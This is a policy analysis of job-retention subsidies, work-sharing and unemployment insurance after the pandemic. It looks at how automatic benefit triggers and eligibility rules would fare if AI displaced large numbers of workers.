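| Scheme | Spending | Jobs supported | Jobs saved | Spending per job saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British furlough | £70 billion | 11.7 million | About 4 million | About £17,500 |
| JobKeeper | A$88.8 billion | About 4 million | 300,000 to 800,000 | A$111,000 to A$296,000 |
| US loans made in 2020 | $510 billion | 94 percent of jobs at small employers | 1.98 to 3.0 million job-years | $169,000 to $258,000 per job-year |

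A job-year is one job kept for one year. The British and Australian costs per job are simply spending divided by jobs saved, and they are not directly comparable with the American figure. The British estimate counts a job as saved even if the worker would otherwise have lost it for only a month or two, which makes the scheme look cheaper.

### Britain's furlough scheme

The British evaluation estimated the number of jobs saved in two ways, one of which compared workers who met the payroll cutoff date with similar workers who did not. In May 2020, employment was 2.4 percentage points higher among those who met the cutoff. Of that group, 25 percent were on furlough, compared with 18 percent of the others, so a seven-point difference in furlough had produced the 2.4-point difference in employment. That implies about one job saved for every three workers furloughed. Applying this ratio to everyone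 on furlough up to October 2020 gives 3.4 million jobs saved, and a similar calculation for the following winter adds 300,000.

This calculation is sensitive to small errors. The first figure would be about 4 million if the true difference in furlough was six points instead of seven, and about 3 million if it was eight. The workers were also unusual, since only 66 percent of either group had been on a payroll in January 2020. Employers may dismiss such workers more quickly than long-serving staff, in which case the method overstates the effect on everyone else.

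The other method was to ask employers what they would have done without the scheme. Their answers imply that it saved 4.4 million jobs, though employers had little reason to understate the effect of a subsidy they had received. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimated that it saved about 8 million, but argued in September 2021 that furlough risked becoming poor value and should end on schedule.

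HM Treasury and HMRC estimate that only 4.7 percent of the scheme's money went to employers who may not have needed it. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If the scheme supported 11.7 million jobs and saved 4 million, nearly two-thirds of the supported jobs would have survived anyway. Without the scheme, some of those workers might have gone unpaid for weeks, so the money was not all wasted, but the 4.7 percent probably covers only the clearest cases.

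About 1.2 million employees were still on furlough when the scheme closed at the end of September 2021. Nine months later, 14.0 percent of them were no longer on any payroll, compared with 6.9 percent of employees who had never been on furlough. Closing the scheme had very little effect on national unemployment. Most of the jobs it supported to the end were evidently viable once customers returned.

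### JobKeeper and the American loans

JobKeeper did most of its good in its first six months, when it tended to support productive firms that were short of cash. The two extensions generally supported less productive firms and slowed workers' movement to more productive ones, though the Australian Government's evaluation describes this effect as small and temporary. At first, firms could qualify by forecasting a fall in turnover, and A$8.9 billion went to established businesses whose turnover then rose. A more critical study by the e61 Institute, reported in the Canberra Times' *Troubled JobKeeper went on too long, harmed productivity*, found that many of the supported jobs would have survived anyway and that the scheme eventually held back wages.

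Autor and colleagues measured the effect of the American loans by using payroll records to compare firms just below the 500-employee limit with firms just above it. About a month after the program started, employment had fallen by roughly 4 percentage points less at the firms below the limit. The gap had halved by July 2020 and disappeared by September. They estimate that the loans saved 1.98 million job-years, after adjusting for industry, state and the eligible firms that did not borrow.

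That comparison could miss a larger effect on very small firms, which had less cash to fall back on. The researchers compared early borrowers with later ones among firms with fewer than 50 employees. Five weeks after a loan, employment was about 12 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Including this result raises the estimate to 3.0 million job-years.

The workers' pay and benefits averaged $58,200 a year, so each job-year cost the government three to four times what the worker received. Only 23 to 34 percent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went to business owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers, and the richest fifth of households received 72 percent of the total. Even the lower estimate of jobs saved may be too high, because the researchers found no statistically significant effect after July 2020 but assumed that the effect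 faded gradually until June 2021.

In 2021, the government offered a second round of loans to firms that had already borrowed, targeting those that had lost revenue. Autor and colleagues found no effect on employment from these loans, perhaps because the recovery was already well under way.

The researchers nevertheless defend the decision to lend to almost everyone. Unlike other rich countries, the United States had no system for tracking hours or topping up pay. Building one in spring 2020 would have delayed the money, and firms that got their loans even slightly earlier saved more jobs. But paying workers directly does better in their comparison with other programs. They cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that each dollar of loans added 36 cents to GDP, compared with 67 cents for each dollar of enhanced unemployment benefits.

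### Why employers lay off people they will need again

Employers have reasons to keep useful workers through a downturn. Hiring and training a replacement costs money, and some of what a worker knows is valuable only at that firm. Giupponi and colleagues explain why firms still lay off too many people in recessions. A restaurant may run out of cash before its customers come back. Its staff might prefer a temporary pay cut to losing their jobs, but such agreements are hard to reach. Unemployment insurance (UI) also encourages layoffs when an employer's taxes don't cover the full cost of benefits for the people it lays off.

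To decide whether the next dollar should go to short-time work or UI, their framework considers three effects:

- **Value to the recipient.** UI does better here, because people who lose their jobs suffer larger and longer falls in income than people whose hours are cut.
- **Cost of changed behavior.** Short-time work does better. Earlier research finds that an extra dollar of UI costs the government $1.50 to $2.50 once longer unemployment is included. In Italy during the 2008 recession, an extra euro of short-time work cost about €1.07. A Swiss study found that the savings on unemployment benefits covered the scheme's whole cost.
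- **Effect on the job market.** Short-time work prevents layoffs but can also hold workers in weak firms. Higher UI reduces competition for scarce jobs.

The best evidence that short-time work prevents layoffs also comes from that recession. The Swiss researchers compared firms that officials had approved for the scheme with similar firms they had turned down, and found that the approved firms dismissed far fewer people. In Italy, eligibility depended on a firm's industry and size, so researchers could compare similar firms with and without access. Firms that used the scheme cut hours per employee by about 40 percent and kept correspondingly more workers. The effect was greatest at firms short of cash.

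But Italian firms with low productivity before the recession were twice as likely to use short-time work, and this slowed the growth of more productive firms nearby. The effect was small, though far fewer workers were on the scheme then than in 2020.

The length of the shock makes a large difference to workers. In Germany, workers on short-time work during the 2008 recession had regained their earlier earnings within three years. In Italy, where the recession lasted longer, such workers were still earning 30 percent less, and their incomes were approaching those of people who had lost their jobs at the start. *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs during Recessions?* (Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre, 2022) concludes that short-time work suits large temporary shocks and is less effective when workers need to move to other firms or industries.

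### When AI has taken over the work

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility describes furlough as a bridge until employers' sales recovered (*What happened to furloughed employees after the CJRS closed*). A company that replaces its office administrators with software may have lost no sales. It can afford to keep the administrators but has no work for them.

Suppose the government pays 80 percent of an administrator's $1,000 weekly wage for 26 weeks, at a cost of $20,800. Regular unemployment insurance of $500 a week would cost $13,000 over the same period. If the administrator would be out of work for all 26 weeks either way, preserving the job costs an extra $7,800. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many such jobs come back.

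| Share of subsidized jobs that come back | Extra cost per job preserved |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | $8,700 |
| 50 percent | $15,600 |
| 10 percent | $78,000 |

Many jobs in 2020, when recalls were common, would have been near the top of this table, while jobs lost to automation would probably be near the bottom. The true cost would be higher if a subsidized administrator put off looking for work, or if the employer would have rehired them without a subsidy.

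The usual eligibility tests would also select the wrong firms. JobKeeper required a fall in turnover, so a company that automated successfully and kept its turnover would not qualify. A translation agency losing its clients to AI would qualify, even if those clients were never coming back. Short-time work schemes require reduced hours instead, so one without a strict test of economic difficulty could pay a successful company for hours it had chosen to automate.

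The Australian Government's evaluation recommends a wage subsidy like JobKeeper only for a temporary shock that comes from outside the economy and affects all of it. It advises against using one for a downturn in a single industry or an ordinary recession, when workers need to move to stronger firms. Job losses from AI might eventually affect the whole economy, but they would rarely be temporary.

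Delaying layoffs has some value if too many people would otherwise be looking for new work at once. In Levy Yeyati's retraining model, spreading out layoffs would shorten the queue even if every job eventually disappeared. To spread them out, a subsidy would have to end at different times for different workers. If it ended for everyone on the same day, it would only postpone the congestion.

Raising the employer's share of wages each month is one way to stagger the exits. In Britain, each additional percentage point of wages that employers had to pay reduced the number of jobs on furlough by about 3 percent, although according to the evaluation this estimate is not very robust. Employers would have a reason to first give up the jobs they least expected to need.

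### Sharing the remaining work

AI may take over part of every worker's job rather than the whole of some workers' jobs. An employer could then reduce everyone's hours. *Work-sharing*, the American form of short-time work, pays partial unemployment benefits to people whose hours are cut. During the pandemic, 26 states had such a program.

Suppose software takes over a fifth of the work of a ten-person team. Each worker earns $1,000 a week and would be entitled to $500 a week in unemployment insurance if laid off. The employer could lay off two people or put everyone on a four-day week.

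| | Two layoffs | Four-day week for all |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly income of those laid off | $500 each | None laid off |
| Weekly income of the others | $1,000 each | $900 each ($800 in pay, $100 in benefits) |
| Employer's wage bill | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of benefits | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The employer and the government pay the same in both cases, but with work-sharing nobody loses half their income. If one person a year retires or leaves for another job, the team shrinks to eight within two years without a layoff, and the remaining staff return to full-time hours. Work-sharing can therefore help with a permanent loss of work if the loss is modest and people leave often enough. If AI took over 80 percent of the work, waiting for eight people to leave would take too long.

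Few American employers used work-sharing in 2020. Evermore thinks more of them could have brought staff back part-time if they had known about it, which might have changed the argument over whether benefits were keeping people from returning to work. The Labor Department did not issue guidance on using work-sharing this way until 2021. Autor and colleagues favor a larger work-sharing program and cite proposals to simplify and automate it.

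Even a simpler program might attract few firms. According to the Australian evaluation, short-time work is unlikely to be popular in Australia, partly because employers there can dismiss people cheaply. Most American employers can too, so an employer that expects to need fewer staff permanently may find it easier to lay off two workers than to manage ten part-time schedules.

### Time to retrain and to correct mistakes

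A worker who retrains while still on the payroll keeps an income and avoids a gap in employment. This works best when the employer has another job to fill, such as a bank that needs fewer clerks but more fraud investigators. The bank has little reason to train its clerks for work elsewhere, such as nursing, and a wage subsidy doesn't create more training places. Evermore doubts that long courses are the right priority and would rather rebuild the public Employment Service, whose staff could show people how their existing skills might fit a different job.

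Britain's scheme also let workers prepare for a move by taking a second job while on furlough, unless their contract forbade it. About 1.2 million people were on furlough from one job while drawing pay from another, though most had held the second job since before the scheme began. A similar rule would let an administrator try hospital work before giving up an office job, but the government would be subsidizing someone who already had another wage.

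Employers may also automate too early. A company might replace its customer service staff, then discover three months later that the software cannot handle complicated complaints. If the staff were on furlough, the company could bring them back immediately. If they were on UI, it could try to rehire them, but some might have taken other jobs. Furlough is most valuable where experience at the firm matters and the employer will soon know whether the software works. Fully subsidized furlough could encourage reckless automation by making mistakes cheaper, so the employer should pay part of the cost from the start.

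### Who would get nothing

Job-retention schemes mostly help people who already have secure jobs. A German survey during the pandemic, which Giupponi and colleagues cite, found that workers on short-time work had higher incomes and more resources to draw on than people receiving unemployment insurance, who tended to be younger and less educated. Australia's JobKeeper excluded casual employees with less than a year in their job, and Britain's payroll cutoff excluded some new hires.

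This is a serious weakness if AI continues to reduce hiring more than it causes layoffs. A graduate who has never had a job cannot be furloughed or share someone else's hours. Work-sharing could make a first job harder to find, because an employer waiting for its team to shrink from ten to eight will not replace the first two people who leave.

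## Why did the programs end, and would automatic rules have kept them going?

Each of the main programs had an end date or a fixed amount of money. Continuing a program took a new vote, so opponents only had to wait for it to run out. An *automatic trigger*, a rule in law that starts, extends or ends aid when a statistic crosses a set level, removes the need for that vote. A trigger based on unemployment would have continued the extra weeks of benefits past the December 2020 deadline, but in much of the country it would have turned off within about a month of the date Congress chose. It would not have kept the $600 supplement or the monthly Child Tax Credit going.

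### The $600 and the stopgap that followed

House Democrats voted in May 2020 to keep the $600 supplement until January 2021. Senate Republicans and the White House objected that it paid many people more than their old jobs had. Senate Republicans offered $200 a week until states could switch to a formula based on 70 percent of former pay. According to Evermore, key White House negotiators left for vacation in early August while a $400 compromise was under consideration. Later research found that the supplement had little effect on how quickly people found work, but Congress had hardly any of that evidence in July 2020.

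President Trump then acted without Congress. On August 8 he announced Lost Wages Assistance, which was meant to pay an extra $400 a week, $300 from federal disaster funds and $100 from the states. The states had no money for their share, so the administration let them count the regular benefits they were already paying, and most claimants got $300. People whose regular benefit was below $100 a week got nothing extra.

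The program's $44 billion was enough to pay 30 million claimants $300 a week for about five weeks. States spent much of that time building a system to make the payments, and the program ended on September 5.

### The deadline of December 2020

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) and the extra weeks of benefits were due to expire at the end of the year, when millions of people would lose all their unemployment insurance (UI) benefits. Both parties wanted some kind of renewal but disagreed about its size and what else to include.

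On October 1, the House passed a $2.2 trillion package that would have restored the $600 weekly supplement. The administration offered $1.8 trillion, including $400 a week. Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell wanted to spend about $500 billion, while House Speaker Nancy Pelosi thought the administration's offer was too small. Congress passed a package of about $900 billion in late December. Trump held it for several days while demanding larger stimulus checks, then signed it on December 27, just as the programs were running out.

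The new law extended the programs only until mid-March 2021, so Congress had to vote again within three months. By then Democrats controlled both chambers. The American Rescue Plan moved the end date to early September 2021 and kept the supplement at $300.

### The states that left early

On May 4, 2021, Montana announced that it would stop paying the federal benefits. Three days later, a weak jobs report strengthened the argument that benefits were keeping people at home, and other states followed over the next several weeks. Of the 26 states that announced an early exit, all but Louisiana had Republican governors. Most said they were ending the benefits because employers could not fill their jobs.

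The federal government paid the full cost of these benefits, so states saved almost nothing by leaving the programs. They could leave because the CARES Act ran the programs through voluntary agreements between each state and the Labor Department, which a state could end with 30 days' notice. A governor could therefore end the benefits for everyone in the state before September, when Congress had set them to expire.

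The Biden administration did not defend the programs for long either. On May 10 it reminded claimants that they had to accept suitable work and encouraged states to restore full job-search requirements. In August it called the end of the $300 supplement appropriate, though it said states with high unemployment could use other federal recovery money to keep helping people. Evermore writes that the programs ended in September "with little fanfare".

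### The monthly Child Tax Credit

The advance Child Tax Credit ended because its renewal was one vote short in the Senate. In November 2021 the House passed a one-year renewal as part of Build Back Better, a much larger spending bill. The Senate had 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and no Republican supported the bill. In December Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, announced that he would not vote for it, citing inflation and the national debt. He had also wanted to require parents to work to receive the credit. Republican opponents made a similar argument about work.

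Renewing the credit depended on passing the rest of the bill, including its climate spending. Congress had also created the credit for only one year, so it had to find the money again to continue it. When the last monthly payment went out, consumer prices were rising at nearly 7 percent a year.

Congress has not restored the monthly child tax credit payments. In 2024 the House passed a smaller expansion of the credit by a wide margin, but the Senate blocked it. The 2025 tax law raised the maximum credit from $2,000 to $2,200 per child, but parents with little or no income still do not get the full amount.

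### Did recipients defend the programs?

Cash payments can win political support. In *Government Transfers and Political Support*, Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011) studied a temporary program that paid poor households in Uruguay after an economic crisis. The government chose households by a score, so the researchers could compare those just above and just below the cutoff. Households that got the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the government then in office to the previous one, and the effect continued after the payments ended.

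A test like that is hard to run on the American stimulus checks, because nearly everyone got one. Politicians who sent or promised checks had mixed election results, and too much else was happening in each election to credit or blame the payments. Trump lost in November 2020, after the Treasury had printed his name on millions of checks. In January 2021, Democrats promised larger checks and won two Senate elections in Georgia, which gave them the majority that passed the third round. They lost the House in 2022, a year after that round, when inflation was high.

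Unemployment benefits probably have fewer defenders than checks do. Claimants have little in common except being out of work, and most stop claiming within months. As people went back to work in 2021, fewer had a personal stake in renewing the benefits. Workers displaced by AI might be unemployed longer and have more reason to organize, particularly in occupations with a union or professional association.

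Inflation weakened support among politicians, since Manchin gave it as a reason for his vote. The influence of fraud is easier to see in the bills that followed. While the Democrat Ron Wyden chaired the Senate Finance Committee, he and its senior Republican, Mike Crapo, wrote a joint bill, the *Unemployment Insurance Integrity and Accessibility Act*. The committee's summary of the bill opens with a longer time limit for prosecuting pandemic fraud, followed by permission for states to waive overpayments that were not fraudulent. The two parties could agree on how to handle fraud and overpayments from the pandemic programs, but not on what benefits a future program should provide.

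Blake cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which nearly 80 percent of Americans said that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. The result shows broad support for the goal, but it does not show how many of the same people would pay higher taxes for longer benefits, or would still support those benefits after reports of fraud.

### Why reform bills failed

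None of the emergency unemployment programs became permanent, but Wyden and his allies have tried since 2021 to write some of the programs' features into ordinary law.

| Year | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Draft by Senate Democrats with higher benefits and longer extensions | Left out of Build Back Better |
| 2021 | Separate bill requiring every state to offer 26 weeks | Did not pass |
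| 2023 | Bill in both chambers, with a permanent benefit for the self-employed | Did not pass |
| 2025 | New version, with extra weeks tied to unemployment | No progress after introduction |
| 2026 | Expanded version, with income support for retraining | Draft released in October |

The 2021 draft would have added money to states' unemployment trust funds to help cover the cost of moving to higher benefits, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2021). To pass reform that year without Republican votes, Democrats would have needed the special budget procedure they used for the American Rescue Plan and Build Back Better. By the time they introduced the 2023 bill, Republicans controlled the House. None of the 2025 bill's seven sponsors was Republican. Congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker, records no action on it after July 16, 2025, the day Wyden introduced it.

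The bills would also require a lot from states and employers. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), the newest version, would set the weekly benefit at 75 percent of a worker's weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to the state's maximum. That maximum would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. If the average were $900 a week, the maximum would be at least $600, while Mississippi's is now $235. State payroll taxes on employers would probably rise to pay for this. If a state refused, its employers would lose a credit that now cuts their federal tax from $420 to $42 per worker a year.

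Supporters have usually had to make this case when few people were thinking about unemployment. During a crisis, when interest is high, there is no time to rebuild state systems, so Congress adds temporary programs. The Century Foundation argued in 2021 that members of Congress should fix the systems urgently because their offices had been flooded with requests for help. That pressure faded as people went back to work.

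Federal policy is moving toward stricter conditions for unemployment benefits. In November 2026 the Labor Department proposed a national minimum of five job-search activities a week for anyone claiming benefits. States could use a points system instead, and activities other than contacting employers would count. *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce differences between states. The department is accepting comments until early January 2027.

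### The automatic rule that already exists

Extended Benefits has been part of federal law since 1970. Its basic test uses the *insured unemployment rate*, the share of workers covered by UI who are drawing regular benefits. A state starts offering extra weeks of benefits when that rate averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

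States can add a second test based on the ordinary unemployment rate. Under this test, workers can get 13 extra weeks of benefits when the three-month average reaches 6.5 percent and 20 weeks when it reaches 8 percent. The rate must also be at least 10 percent higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years. States normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, which gives them a reason not to adopt the second test.

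The insured unemployment rate misses many people. A Floridian who has used up 12 weeks of regular benefits is no longer counted, even if still out of work, and a graduate who cannot find a first job is never counted. If AI mainly reduced hiring, the rate might hardly change.

The comparison with earlier years causes a different problem, because a state can lose the extra weeks once unemployment stops rising, even if it stays high. Suppose automation raises a state's unemployment from 4 to 7 percent and it stays there. For two years the state passes the second test, because 7 percent is well above the old rate. In the third year its rate is no higher than in the previous two, so it fails the test and the extra weeks stop.

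In 2020 Congress added a separate program of extra weeks of benefits instead of relying on this one. Evermore describes the confusion that followed when some people moved from one program to the other and the Labor Department had to tell states which benefits to pay first.

### How Wyden's bills would change it

The 2026 bill would rewrite the triggers and have the federal government pay the full cost. Blake reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes the bill as an expansion of the 2025 one. That earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), has the same top threshold and lists each lower one. A state qualifies if either its own unemployment rate or the national one, averaged over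 three months, reaches the level in the first column.

| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks | Additional unemployed people needed, starting from 4.0 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 | 2.6 million |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 | 4.3 million |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 | 6.0 million |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 | 7.7 million |

The last column assumes a labor force of 170 million. The 2025 bill would add the 52 weeks to the regular weeks, though Blake's comparison with today's 26 makes 52 sound like the total.

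The 2025 bill also has a trigger based on how fast unemployment is rising. It turns on in every state when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed this test in 2019 to start automatic payments to households early in a recession. By itself, the trigger provides 13 weeks of benefits. If unemployment is also at least 5.5 percent, it adds 13 weeks to the number in the table.

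This trigger is harder to turn off than to turn on. It turns off only when the average has fallen for at least two months in a row, is below 5.5 percent and is less than 1.5 percentage points above its level when the trigger turned on. People with extra weeks left when their state's trigger turned off could keep drawing them for up to six months.

States would have much less freedom to refuse than they had in 2021. The new triggers would apply regardless of state law, and states must already offer Extended Benefits for their employers to receive the federal tax credit, so a governor could not end these benefits with 30 days' notice. The higher standards for regular benefits would be enforced through the same credit, so a state could still reject them if it was willing to let its employers pay more federal tax.

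### What these rules would have done in 2020 and 2021

The 2025 thresholds can be applied to the unemployment rates that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published during the pandemic.

| Date | Three-month average | Extra weeks at that level | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2020 | 13.0% | 52 | The $600 supplement lapsed |
| Late December 2020 | 7.2% | 26 | Federal programs ran out and restarted late |
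| Mid-June 2021 | 6.0% | 13 | The first states left |
| Early September 2021 | 5.5% | 13 | The remaining programs ended |
| Early October 2021 | 5.1% | None | |

The trigger for rising unemployment would have added 13 weeks on each of the first four dates, so the extra weeks would have continued through December 2020 without a vote. States could not have ended them in June 2021. By October, only states whose own unemployment was high, such as California and Nevada, would still have qualified, though people elsewhere could have collected their remaining weeks.

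An automatic rule would have prevented the interruptions without changing the end date much. The unemployment rate fell quickly in 2021, so any rule that followed it closely would have reduced aid quickly too.

The other programs would have done worse under these rules. Extra weeks of benefits don't raise the weekly amount, so the $600 would still have lapsed in July 2020. But the 2025 bill would raise benefits to 100 percent of former pay in public health emergencies and major disasters, according to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office. If that increase had depended on the COVID-19 emergency declaration, it could have lasted until May 2023, long after employers had begun to complain of labor shortages. It would also probably not help workers displaced by AI, because a wave of office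 layoffs is not a public health emergency or a major disaster.

In place of PUA, the 2025 bill would create a permanent Jobseeker Allowance of $250 a week for people who qualify for little or no regular UI, including freelancers and new entrants to the labor force. When unemployment is above 7.5 percent, self-employed people with records of their income could get about 75 percent of their former earnings. Under these rules, a freelancer who had earned $1,000 a week would have received about $750 a week in summer 2020 but only $250 by December, when the average unemployment rate had fallen to 7.2 percent. Reducing the payment gradually as unemployment fell could avoid such a sharp drop.

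### Two million displaced workers

Suppose AI puts 2 million people out of work and they all keep looking for jobs. In a labor force of 170 million, that would raise the unemployment rate by about 1.2 percentage points, from 4.0 to 5.2 percent. That is below the lowest threshold in the 2025 bill and far below the 8.5 percent needed for the top tier.

The trigger for rising unemployment would help if the losses came quickly. If all 2 million people lost their jobs in the same month, the three-month average would rise by 0.4 points after one month and 0.8 after two, so the trigger would turn on when the second month's figures came out. Everyone would get 13 extra weeks, for a total of 39. But if the same losses were spread evenly over three years, unemployment would rise by only 0.4 points a year and the trigger would never turn on.

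Extra weeks of benefits triggered by fast job losses could also end too soon. If unemployment peaked at 5.2 percent and then fell to 5.1 and 5.0, the extra weeks could stop while most of the displaced workers were still looking for work. Hiring in hospitals and construction might account for the whole improvement, with no recovery in the workers' old occupations.

If some of the 2 million gave up looking for work, the unemployment rate would also rise less, making the trigger less likely to extend their aid. If a quarter of them left the labor force, roughly the share that leaves on the fast path of Levy Yeyati's model, unemployment would rise to only 4.9 percent. If half of them left, it would rise to 4.6 percent.

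The major displacement scenario in Dynan and colleagues' work shows the same weakness. Unemployment would rise from 4.0 to 6.0 percent, which would trigger only 13 extra weeks of benefits, even with about 10 million people out of work because of AI. A trigger based on national unemployment works best for a shock that resembles an ordinary recession.

### Triggers based on occupation or long-term unemployment

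Large job losses in one occupation can have little effect on the national unemployment rate. If an occupation that employs 1.5 million people lost a tenth of its jobs in a year, the 150,000 losses would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the national rate. A trigger based on occupation could extend benefits for those workers when unemployment claims from their occupation rose far above normal.

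California already collects some of the necessary data. People who apply for benefits there choose their occupation from a standard list, and the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* matches each occupation to a score for its exposure to AI. California Policy Lab's *Technical Appendix Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data* (2026) explains that the scores combine ratings for the individual tasks in each occupation. There are two versions, one for what AI could do and one for observed exposure.

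These data would need improvement before they were used to set benefits. An applicant who could describe a job as either "bookkeeper" or "office manager" would have a reason to choose whichever brought longer benefits. Employers could report occupations along with wages, but most states do not require this. The California data also leave out everyone who did not qualify for UI or never applied. For small occupations, the trigger would need a minimum number of claims so that one company's layoffs did not set it off.

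Long-term unemployment is another possible signal, since displaced workers differ from people on temporary layoff mainly in how long they take to find work. According to *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026), about 2 million Americans had been unemployed for more than six months in September 2026. They made up close to three in ten of the unemployed, at a time when overall unemployment was too low to set off any trigger in the table.

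Such a trigger would react late, because people don't count as long-term unemployed until they have been out of work for six months. In states with 12 weeks of benefits, payments would run out well before then. The trigger would also have to use the number of long-term unemployed, or their share of the labor force, instead of their share of the unemployed. Their share of the unemployed fell sharply in April 2020, because millions of people had just lost their jobs.

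A law could combine these tests, using rising unemployment to start aid after a sudden shock and long-term unemployment to keep it going. Neither test counts people who have stopped looking for work. To include them, the trigger would also need a measure of employment, such as the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job, which falls whether or not people who lose their jobs look for new ones.

### The case for leaving the decision to Congress

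The pandemic response is a good argument for letting legislators decide. A rule written in 2019 would probably have added weeks of benefits, as earlier emergency programs had. Congress saw that freelancers and parents without child care also needed help, and created PUA within weeks. An automatic rule for AI could also provide the wrong kind of aid. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that UI was never designed for large, prolonged disruptions or for retraining.

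Statistics can also give false alarms. In August 2024, the unemployment figures passed Sahm's test, but no recession followed. Had the 2025 bill been in force, every state would have started paying 13 extra weeks of benefits, fully funded by the federal government. In summer 2021, unemployment was still above 5.5 percent even though job openings had reached a record. A simple trigger would use only one of these figures, whereas a legislator could consider both, along with inflation.

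Voters can more easily hold members of Congress responsible for spending they approved than for spending set by a formula that an earlier Congress wrote. Automatic aid is also harder to pass. Budget officials count its expected cost when Congress votes on it, so sponsors may have to propose a tax increase years before any crisis, whereas the emergency laws of 2020 added to the debt. Wyden has proposed a tax on data centers to help pay for support for workers.

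But Congress has a poor record of acting on time. After the 2008 financial crisis, it let expanded benefits lapse when unemployment was nearly 10 percent, according to Senator Bennet's office (2024). In 2020, Congress had a proposal from Representative Don Beyer's office, the Worker Relief And Security Act, that would have automatically restarted all three emergency unemployment programs whenever a president declared a new COVID-19 emergency. Congress instead chose fixed end dates and did not act before the first one passed.

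Under an automatic rule, Congress could still vote to end the aid early or add a supplement, but if legislators failed to agree, payments would continue. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favors using UI in this way because it already exists in every state and can respond to many kinds of shock.

Automatic triggers make the most sense for extra weeks of benefits, because these go only to people who are still out of work and can stop gradually as those people find jobs. Triggers make less sense for large supplements or universal checks, which can add to inflation if they arrive when the economy is recovering. Congress could make the extra weeks automatic and still decide on larger payments itself.

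## Should aid go only to people who lose jobs to AI?

Aid probably should not go only to people who lose jobs to AI, because officials would have to decide why each job disappeared. Two American programs with similar rules had serious problems. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) required a COVID-related reason for being out of work, and states later demanded money back from people they had paid correctly. Trade Adjustment Assistance required evidence that foreign competition had cost the job, and it never reached many of the workers Congress meant it for. It would be simpler to base aid on what has happened to the worker, such as how long they have been out of work or how much less their next job pays.

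### A COVID reason for every week

Early in the pandemic, several states asked PUA applicants for their COVID-related reason only once, on the first claim. In fall 2020 the Labor Department told states to collect a reason for every week of benefits. The states then had to ask everyone who had received PUA that year for the missing reasons, as Evermore recounts. Anyone who did not reply counted as overpaid, even if the question had never reached them.

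A freelancer who had drawn $200 a week for 30 weeks could therefore owe $6,000, plus the weekly supplements that came with the benefit, because of missing paperwork. At first states could not forgive these debts, because Congress had modeled PUA on a program for people put out of work by natural disasters, and that program did not allow waivers. Congress permitted waivers in December 2020. The following May, the department let states cancel debts for whole groups of people at once, but only for two kinds of mistake in calculating the benefit, which did not include a missing weekly reason.

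The rule also did little to stop fraud. Applicants declared their own reason for being out of work, so a thief could simply choose one that qualified. PUA was the only large pandemic unemployment program with such a rule, and it had the worst record on fraud.

A weekly rule would be even harder to apply to AI. Suppose a company replaces a bookkeeper with software in March, and by September the bookkeeper is applying to hospitals that have stopped hiring to save money. Nobody could say with confidence whether AI was still the reason the bookkeeper was unemployed in a given week.

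### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962, federal investigators decided whether foreign competition had caused workers to lose their jobs. President Kennedy proposed the program as part of an effort to lower tariffs, arguing that workers hurt by foreign competition should not bear all the losses from a policy that benefited the country.

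In the program's later form, workers who had lost their jobs, or were about to, petitioned the Labor Department as a group. A union, employer or state agency could also file on their behalf. Investigators then checked whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. If the department certified the group, each worker could apply to the state for benefits.

The benefits were more generous than regular unemployment insurance (UI), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). The program paid for retraining and help with finding a job. People who had used up their UI and were in training could keep receiving the same weekly amount, for up to 130 weeks in total. Workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paying job could instead receive *wage insurance*, a temporary payment covering part of the difference between their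 old and new pay.

How many workers qualified for trade adjustment aid depended heavily on who judged their petitions. The original law required imports resulting from trade agreements to be the major cause of the job loss. Leibenluft (2026) recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that officials approved none of the 26 petitions workers filed in roughly the first six years. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate was 81 percent in 1980, but fell below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982 after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Far fewer workers then applied, and one expert thought many workers believed the program had ended.

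Testing whether AI caused a job loss gives officials a lot of discretion, and a new administration can use that discretion to shrink a program without asking Congress to repeal it. The test also takes time. The Trade Act of 1974 gave investigators 60 days to decide on a petition, which is most of the 12 weeks that regular unemployment insurance now lasts in Florida.

### What the program achieved

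TAA seems to have helped the people who used it. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hyman that found its training and other support raised participants' wages and earnings over the following decade and made them more likely to stay in the labor force. The gain in annual earnings had faded by the end of the decade, perhaps because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted.

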